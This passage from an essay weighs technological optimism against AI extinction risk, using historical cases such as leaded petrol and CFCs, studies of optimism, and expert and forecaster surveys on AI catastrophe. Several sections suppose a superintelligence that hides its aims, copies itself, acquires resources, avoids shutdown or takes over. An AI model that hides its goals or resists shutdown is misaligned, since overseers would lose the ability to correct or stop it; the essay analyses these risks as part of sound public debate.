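As Henderson had predicted, hundreds of millions of people used leaded petrol for decades without discovering what it did to them, partly because there was hardly anyone unexposed to compare them with. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would. Catalytic converters then helped for a reason unrelated to health. Lead ruins the catalyst, so cars fitted with them needed unleaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

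McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Removing lead from petrol protected later children but could not reverse the harm to those already exposed.

Midgley also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators from about 1930. They seemed harmless until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break them apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Some countries restricted the use of CFCs in spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted because the models left out reactions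 on icy clouds. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and went on to phase out almost all CFCs.

The regulation of CFCs is probably the best historical case for constructive optimism, because scientists identified the danger from theory a decade before anyone saw the damage. A 2009 simulation led by Paul Newman of NASA found that unregulated CFCs would have destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. With regulation, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, according to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022.

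But people were also lucky that manufacturers chose chlorine compounds rather than bromine compounds. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively as chlorine. He thought bromine compounds could have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

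Luck mattered even more on 26 September 1983, when Soviet warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could not have started a war himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war. But it was one of the tensest times of the Cold War, only weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and a different officer might have passed on the warning as real.

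### When caution cost lives

The European Medicines Agency gave the malaria vaccine RTS,S a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization did not recommend it for wide use until 2021, a delay of six years. Malaria still causes about 17% of deaths between the ages of one month and five years, or some 440,000 in 2024, according to UNICEF.

Penny and colleagues (2016) compared four models of the vaccine and estimated that four doses would prevent 484 deaths per 100,000 children (range 189 to 859). The first large allocation, 18 million doses over three years, was enough for about 1.5 million children a year. If the same supply had been available six years earlier, it would have saved about 44,000 lives (range 17,000 to 77,000). The number of lives lost to the delay could be higher, since earlier approval might have encouraged the manufacturer to produce more.

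The WHO did have reasons to wait. In the main trial, vaccinated children had more cases of meningitis, and vaccinated girls had a higher death rate than other girls. Pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi later found no sign of either problem, and deaths among eligible children fell by 13%. The delay therefore produced useful knowledge, but the pilots began only in 2019, and starting them earlier could have produced it sooner.

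Estimates for nuclear power are much larger and less certain. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, calculated that nuclear power might have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths from air pollution if it had kept growing and getting cheaper as it did before the late 1960s. That is a large assumption, and rising costs and weak demand for electricity also slowed reactor construction. Germany's closure of reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident is easier to study, because coal replaced much of their output. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

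These deaths are also harder to notice than those a new technology causes. The relatives of a child who dies of malaria rarely know that an earlier vaccine would have saved her, so regulators feel less pressure to correct excessive caution than to correct a dangerous approval. This is a serious point in favour of Andreessen and More. Still, both decisions could be reversed, since the WHO could approve the vaccine later and Germany could have kept its reactors running.

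### What survivors can infer

A list of harms that people have repaired cannot show how common irreparable harms are. If an irreparable harm had destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to record it.

Human survival is still some evidence that the average invention carries a low risk of extinction. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions and none has caused extinction. If each had carried a 0.3% chance of doing so, people would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving them all, so the average risk was probably lower than that. An optimist could apply this figure to superintelligence only if superintelligence is a typical invention, which risk-focused critics deny.

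Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that even this use of history is misleading. They write mainly about natural disasters such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance of such a disaster in a given period, and Q the chance that people survive it. Among observers who are alive afterwards, the share with the disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

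If 200 planets like the earth each had a 50% chance of a disaster (P), and their inhabitants had a 10% chance of surviving it (Q), then on average 100 planets would be struck and ten of those would keep their inhabitants. Of the 110 planets still inhabited, only ten, or 9%, would have a disaster in their records. Observers who took 9% as the true chance of disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as disasters become deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give people no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom had already argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that the earth's long survival gives false security, since observers can only find that their own species has survived.

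The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is a mistake. He agrees that survivors on a dangerous planet will tend to find few disasters in their past. But long survival is also evidence that the planet is not very dangerous, and he shows that the two effects cancel out. With a long enough record, people should expect the true rate of disasters to be close to the rate they observe.

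For example, suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which life survived. The chance of an eruption in each period might be 1/2 or 1/11. The probability of exactly this record is proportional to (1/2)^11 if the chance is 1/2 and to (1/11) × (10/11)^10 if it is 1/11, so the record is about 72 times as likely in the second case. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect this ratio.

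Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the earth from safety. Unlike people on earth, she could have seen life there end, but she and they know the same facts about past eruptions. He sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions.

In the forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Rose (2024) found the paper persuasive, and most of the replies agreed. One participant said the older argument was right that treating a past frequency of zero as the true probability must be too optimistic. But the same is true of rain during a drought, so the error doesn't depend on whether observers survive. Another participant found that a slight shadow reappears if there are many planets and people reason about their place among observers in certain disputed ways, but doubted that it was ever large.

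Thomas's argument seems right, so optimists can again use some of their evidence. How much they can use depends on how long people have faced a particular risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) uses the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1-in-14,000 chance of ending humanity each year, people would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. In their simplest model, correcting for the supposed bias never doubles this upper limit. They add that nobody can give a similar guarantee for dangers that earlier humans did not face.

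Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. If the yearly risk of catastrophe had been 5%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been less than 2%, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance would have been 44%, so the record is weak evidence either way. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so there is no record of people living with it.

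### What the successful corrections had in common

In each successful case, people could detect the harm, they had time to act before it became overwhelming, enough of them survived to respond, and someone had the power to stop it. The table compares these cases with the kind of superintelligence that critics fear.

| Danger | How people detected it | Time to respond | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
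| Electrical fires | Insurers' losses | Years, with limited damage from each fire | Insurers and testers, by refusing approval |
| Toxic drugs | Illness and deaths | Days to seize a bad drug; decades to develop good tests | Regulators and drug companies |
| Smog | Stinging eyes and brown air | Decades | Lawmakers and carmakers |
| Leaded petrol | Slowly, through measurements of lead in people and the environment | Decades, with permanent harm to many children | Governments and oil companies |
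| Loss of ozone | Theory first, then measurements | 13 years from the first warning to a treaty | Governments and a fairly small number of manufacturers |
| Hostile superintelligence | Perhaps not at all, if it hid its aims | Possibly very little | Perhaps nobody, once it was powerful enough |

The last row describes a feared outcome, which people may be able to change. Weaker AI systems already cause incidents that developers can study, much as insurers studied fires. *Extinction of the human species* also notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and people would have to fail to learn about it and respond. These conditions are hard for a virus or a volcano to meet, but less hard for an intelligent opponent, which could look for survivors and adapt to what they did.

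The ozone case is the most useful model for a constructive optimist because people acted on a theory before the worst of the damage occurred. They still needed years to agree and companies that could make substitutes, and the chemical they were removing could not act to stop them. Before building superintelligence, people would have to secure equivalent conditions: reliable ways to detect hidden aims, a pace slow enough for them to respond, and the ability to shut a system down even if it tried to prevent them.

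## Psychological studies of whether optimism improves results

The people who cleaned up car exhaust and saved the ozone layer worked for years before they succeeded. Danaher thinks people are more likely to persist like this if they believe they can succeed, citing psychological studies of illness and romance. These studies show that confident people often cope better with trouble. They are much weaker evidence that confidence leads to success, and none of them concerns a whole society or a danger that leaves no second chance.

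### The studies behind the claim

Taylor, Kemeny and colleagues compared 238 gay and bisexual men in Los Angeles who knew they had HIV with 312 who knew they did not (*Optimism, Coping, Psychological Distress, and High-Risk Sexual Behavior Among Men at Risk*, 1992). The men with HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS. This was probably a response to the diagnosis, because among men who had chosen not to learn their results, those with HIV were no more optimistic than those without it.

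Men who were optimistic about avoiding AIDS reported slightly healthier habits, such as exercising and getting enough sleep. But this optimism and fatalism together explained only 3% of the variation in those habits, and optimism was not linked to unsafe sex. General optimism, a lasting tendency to expect good outcomes, explained 34% of the variation in distress but did not predict healthier habits.

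Taylor, Lichtman and Wood (1984), in *Attributions, Beliefs About Control, and Adjustment to Breast Cancer*, interviewed 78 women from one private practice. Women who thought they had some control over their cancer had adjusted better psychologically, as had women who thought their doctors or treatment could control it. Those who believed both scored about one standard deviation higher on adjustment than those who believed neither. The researchers measured adjustment only once and did not study survival. Their result supports trust in experts about as well as it supports belief in one's own agency.

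Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, asked 98 dating couples and 82 mostly married couples to rate themselves and each other. People generally saw their partners more favourably than the partners saw themselves, and those who idealised their partners most were happiest. The couples were surveyed only once, so happiness may have caused the flattering ratings. *The Self-Fulfilling Nature of Positive Illusions in Romantic Relationships* (1996) is more persuasive because it surveyed dating couples three times in a year. Couples who idealised each other at the start were more likely to stay together, and people gradually came to share their partners' flattering view of them.

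This belief seems to make itself true, but it is mainly about another person, who, unlike a tumour, can notice it and respond to it.

Danaher's broadest source is *Optimism and Hope in Chronic Disease* (Schiavon, Marchetti and colleagues, 2017), a review of 29 studies, 27 of which linked optimism or hope to a healthier profile of some kind. The review describes nine of the studies as randomised controlled trials, which would normally be strong evidence of cause and effect. But at least one of the nine followed 999 Dutch people aged 65 to 85, without assigning anyone to be optimistic, and found that optimists were less likely to die during the study. The optimists may have differed from the pessimists in ways the researchers did not measure.

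Rasmussen, Scheier and Greenhouse (2009) averaged results from 83 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between optimism and physical health, so optimism accounts for about 3% of the variation in health. The correlation was 0.21 when people rated their own health but 0.11 when researchers used objective measures.

### Survival, and which way the cause runs

Danaher does not cite the most striking result in favour of unrealistic hope, which comes from a study of 78 men with AIDS described in *Psychological Resources, Positive Illusions, and Health* (Taylor, Kemeny and colleagues, 2000). Two-thirds of the men died before the study ended. Men who accepted that they might die and prepared for the worst typically died nine months earlier than the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for symptoms, immune-cell counts, depression and many other factors.

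Even so, some men may have accepted death because they could feel themselves declining in ways the tests missed. The result also fits poorly with Danaher's explanation that belief works by changing what people do. The men who accepted death looked after their health just as carefully as the others and were somewhat more likely to take AZT, the only treatment then available.

Larger studies of cancer patients have mostly found that optimism has no effect on survival. A French study of 101 patients with head and neck cancer, included in the review by Schiavon and colleagues, found that optimists were more likely to survive the first year. But Coyne and colleagues (2007) followed 1,093 patients with the same type of cancer, 646 of whom died, and found that emotional well-being did not predict how long they lived. Emotional well-being is not quite the same as optimism, but Schofield and colleagues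 (2004) measured optimism itself in 179 lung cancer patients and also found no effect. The largest cancer study in the review, of 2,967 women with early breast cancer, found no link between optimism and further cancer or death.

The results for heart disease are more encouraging, perhaps because habits such as exercise matter more there. But Avvenuti, Baiardini and Giardini (2016), in *Optimism's Explicative Role for Chronic Diseases*, noted that researchers knew far more about which diseases optimism was relevant to than about how it acted on them.

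The Human Flourishing Lab's *The Psychological Building Blocks of Agency* (2025) calls efficacy, the belief that one can complete a goal, a robust predictor of success, but success can also produce confidence. In the studies that Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) examined, which had followed the same people over time, confidence was more a result of doing well than a cause of it. The correlation between confidence and later performance fell from 0.23 to 0.06 once they allowed for the steady trend in each person's confidence. The correlation between past performance and later confidence fell only from 0.40 to 0.30.

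### Beliefs that lead to action

Bortolotti (2018), in *Optimism, Agency, and Success*, accepts that optimism has mixed results and tries to explain which beliefs help. Bortolotti rejects both the traditional view that only accurate beliefs help and the view that small exaggerations help while large ones do harm, because some of the beliefs that seemed to help patients were badly wrong. For example, some women with breast cancer were well adjusted while insisting they had recovered, although their records showed the disease progressing.

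Bortolotti thinks a belief helps when it makes people feel capable and keeps them working towards a goal after a setback. A patient has a reason to change her habits if she thinks she can influence her health, but not if she thinks she could never become ill. Bortolotti also gives the example of students who overrated their academic ability. They felt better than their classmates did at first, but their grades were no better, and over time they lost self-esteem and interest in their studies. When they missed the grades they expected, they decided that grades mattered less.

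The HIV study fits this account less well than Bortolotti suggests. She quotes a later summary in which the optimistic men used avoidance less. In the original results, infected men who were optimistic about AIDS sought more support from others, but they also tried harder not to think about the disease.

The account also needs a way to tell in advance which beliefs will lead to action. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen provides one by distinguishing expectations, or judgements of how likely success is, from fantasies, or pleasant daydreams about having succeeded. Oettingen and Wadden (1991) followed 25 obese women through a year of treatment. Those who expected to succeed lost about 12 kilograms more than those who did not, but those with the most positive fantasies lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative ones.

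That study was small and observational, but Kappes and Oettingen (2011) found a similar effect in experiments. People asked to imagine a wonderful week ahead felt less energetic than people who imagined it more neutrally, and the less energetic people went on to achieve less. Daydreaming may give people some of the satisfaction of success before they have done the work.

Oettingen's alternative is mental contrasting, in which people imagine reaching a goal and then the main obstacle in their way. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) pooled 24 tests of this technique used with if-then plans, such as "if I feel tired after work, I will go for a run anyway". The combination improved results by about 0.34 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

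The experiments on mental contrasting are better evidence for Bortolotti's view than the studies of patients, because researchers assigned people to use the technique. But mental contrasting raises effort only when people have good reason to expect success. When the prospects are poor, it makes them more likely to give up. The experiments therefore partly support Danaher's advice to cultivate confidence, but people also need to judge which goals deserve it.

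### Underestimated risks and late projects

People often misjudge their own prospects. In Weinstein (1980), American students thought they were, on average, 15% more likely than their classmates to experience good events and 20% less likely to experience bad ones, which cannot be true of a whole group. The Brains Blog's *Optimism ignorance or hope* reports that leading epidemiologists predicted in January 2020 that Covid could infect 40–70% of the world's population, but in February people in many European countries put their own risk at around 1%. Part of that gap probably came from ignorance of the forecasts rather than optimism.

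People also tend to be too optimistic when they plan. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, their average prediction was only 49 days.

An optimistic deadline might still be useful if it made people work faster. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) tested this by nudging some people to predict that they would finish a task earlier. These people started sooner, but they finished sooner only if they could do the task in one sitting, not if it took several sessions. Building an institution or making AI safe is the longer kind of task.

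Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28% across all the projects and 45% for railways. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues blamed deliberate understatement more than honest optimism, because promoters are more likely to win approval with low figures. If they are right, teaching planners about their biases would not solve the problem.

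In 1967, the economist Albert Hirschman defended underestimating difficulties. He argued that people would never start projects if they foresaw every obstacle, and that once committed, they often find solutions they did not know they were capable of. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2016) checked this against 2,062 projects and found the pattern Hirschman described in only about 22% of them. In the rest, unexpected benefits did not make up for unexpected costs.

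### From individuals to societies

Danaher's argument depends on people believing in what humanity can do together, which none of his sources measured. The closest evidence concerns collective efficacy, a group's shared belief that it can do a task. Stajkovic, Lee and Nyberg (2009) combined results from more than 6,000 groups and found a correlation of 0.35 between this belief and performance, twice the correlation between optimism and health. But teams that perform well also have reason to be confident. Most of these groups also had a common task and members who knew each other, which rival AI companies and governments lack.

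Confidence that a society will succeed can even reduce effort, because each person can leave the work to others. In an experiment on climate change messages by Hornsey and Fielding (2016), people who read that the world was making progress on emissions felt less at risk and were less motivated to act than those who read a gloomier account. An optimist who wants people to act should therefore tell them what they can do and be careful about reporting progress.

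Groups also face a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several groups can take a dangerous step alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, so a bias that does little harm in one group can do much more when many are able to act. Suppose ten companies independently assess the same unsafe AI system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and launching it. The chance that at least one launches it is about 40%. If greater optimism raises each company's chance of error to 10%, the chance of a launch rises to about 65%.

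### Fatalism and warnings

Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. A sound bank may fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If talented researchers decide that alignment is hopeless and leave the field, they make failure more likely. In the HIV study, fatalistic men were more distressed and relied more on self-blame and escape. Yet they also reported slightly fewer sexual partners at the start, so their fear may have made some more careful. Six months later, fatalism predicted fewer partners among uninfected men but more among infected men, who may have felt they had less to protect.

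Research on frightening messages helps explain the difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it did not. Warnings therefore need not produce despair, and they work better when they include a practical remedy.

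This supports Crawford's advice to admit a problem fully and work on a solution. It is also compatible with the risk-focused position, since Yudkowsky and Soares pair their warning with a demand for international action. But most of the experiments were about health advice with a known remedy, such as using sunscreen or getting a vaccine. Nobody can yet offer the public an equally dependable way to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence.

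### When failure allows no second attempt

The benefit Bortolotti describes comes largely from persistence, which helps only if people can try again. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 20% chance of success. Someone who gives up after two attempts has a 36% chance of success, while someone confident enough to make ten has an 89% chance. If the first failure is fatal, both have a 20% chance, and confidence helps only if it improves their preparations.

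Optimism may well improve results in alignment research on weak systems, which allows many attempts, because people who expect to succeed eventually are more likely to keep going. This part of the work resembles the situations in the studies, and Danaher's case for optimism is strongest here. The decision to launch a superintelligence is different if, as Yudkowsky argues, it allows only one attempt.

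Bortolotti discusses research on preparedness, which suggests that optimism helps people pursue opportunities, while realism helps them respond to changed circumstances. People also tend to become less optimistic just before they learn their results, which protects them from disappointment. With a launch decision, the doubts would have to come earlier, while people could still act on them. One way to arrange this is to have confident people do the safety research and give others, who gain nothing from a launch, the power to prevent it.

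Those others would still need a sound estimate of the danger. Flyvbjerg recommends correcting optimistic forecasts by checking how similar projects turned out, which works for railways because people have built many. For superintelligence, people would first have to choose which past events to treat as similar, and optimists and pessimists will choose differently.

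## Forecasts and surveys of experts and the public

People don't agree on which past cases are similar to superintelligence, so they have to estimate its danger by judgement. Researchers began collecting these judgements from AI scientists in 2016, and later added skilled forecasters and the public. The results help show whether optimists and their critics disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how much danger is worth accepting, or both.

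### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The team asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

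Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction caused by people being unable to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. But extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording may have doubled the typical answer.

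About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be better for humanity.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question had risen to 10%. Researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

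### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

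Some of the tournament's other forecasts can now be checked. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but they greatly overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

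The errors about AI are a weak reason on their own to dismiss the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. FRI also found no significant correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The errors matter more if a low estimate of danger depends on AI arriving slowly, and FRI's next project suggested that many such estimates do.

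### Worried and sceptical forecasters work together

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. To investigate, FRI brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists whom FRI expected to give estimates above 10%.

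The sceptics read arguments for taking AI risk seriously, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excludes lock-in without such a collapse.

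| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
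| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

At the end, the sceptics' highest estimate was 2% and the worried group's lowest was 2.4%, so the two groups' estimates still did not overlap. Six worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three did so because policymakers had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. It may explain more of the disagreement among AI experts in general. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and the least worried tended to know the least about them.

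### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if such a system were found, and the worried participants would worry less if it were not, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. But on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

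The two sides mostly differed on what evidence would change their minds. The worried participants' best cruxes were about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Rosenberg and colleagues found that neither AI's near-term economic effects nor its progress in many abilities was a strong crux. Achievements such as proving the Riemann hypothesis may therefore do little to settle how dangerous AI is, even if they change people's minds about how soon it will surpass humans.

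The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said that demonstrations of danger would change their views. Constructive optimists often take a similar approach, but if Yudkowsky is right that alignment must work on the first critical attempt, a convincing demonstration could come too late.

Another good crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Peers who did so might have learned something important, but people may also just follow the views of those around them.

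### Agreement about the distant future

The sceptics and the worried participants came much closer to agreement when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Both groups also expected AI to surpass people in most mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how quickly this would threaten human survival. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would remain difficult and that society would respond. The worried participants reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals, when humans arrived.

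The similar totals could still reflect different views of extinction, because the question combined it with harms that people might recover from. But the difference in timing matters a great deal to an optimist who relies on learning, because people could build institutions, see them fail and replace them many times between 2023 and 2450. There are only 22 years between 2023 and 2045, about as long as American scientists took to learn to test drugs reliably for safety.

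In this project, the two sides seemed to differ more in their probabilities than in their values. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The project did not require participants to agree on how much delay they would accept to reduce the danger. In the formal models, the acceptable delay depends on whether one counts only people alive now or the whole human future, so people with the same probabilities can disagree about it.

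People's actions are a poor guide to their values on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, which is higher than the worried group's final median, yet he runs Anthropic, which builds frontier AI. He may care less about the danger than the participants did, or he may think that others would build such systems anyway and that Anthropic makes them safer.

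### Forecasts for AI in 2026

Since summer 2025, FRI has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI solved two of the seven within about a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

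On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a much earlier estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace the best human ones in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the member who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

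Others expect a longer wait. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil of Mechanize gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts cover different events, and AI could replace researchers years before it replaces manual workers such as plumbers.

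Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The leaders could still be wrong about the next step, because automating research may be harder than improving on existing tests. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also change quickly. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one member of the project had moved the expected date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028.

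The earlier AGI arrives, the less time governments have to learn. They took thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on the Montreal Protocol. If AGI comes in 2050, governments could take that long to negotiate an agreement on AI and still have a decade to correct it. But if AI starts to replace the best researchers in 2027, governments would have to rely mainly on safeguards that already exist or that they could introduce within months.

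In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Slow progress might also mean that AI will never become as powerful, so timing may not explain the whole difference between the two estimates.

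The panel also expects large benefits from rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that people cannot yet eradicate. The forecasts therefore give some support to both Andreessen and his critics.

Paul Christiano's position shows how much timing can matter. He had expected people to learn a lot from weaker systems before any critical attempt, but in November 2026 he warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

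### What the public thinks

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

People can find AI useful and still fear it. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Respondents could have meant very different percentages by "somewhat likely", so the poll can't be compared with the researchers' estimates.

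Public worry about AI extends beyond disasters. In FRI's 2026 surveys, the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. But only 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Two-thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, a harm that forecasts of catastrophe do not cover.

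### How much the estimates can tell

The results depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and got responses from only about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same question. Many of them presumably came because they were already worried.

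Estimates can also be hard to reconcile. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave each of 18 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 85%. FRI's experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031, although their question also counted events with as few as 50 deaths. The risks are not independent, but they would have to overlap almost completely for the two results to agree.

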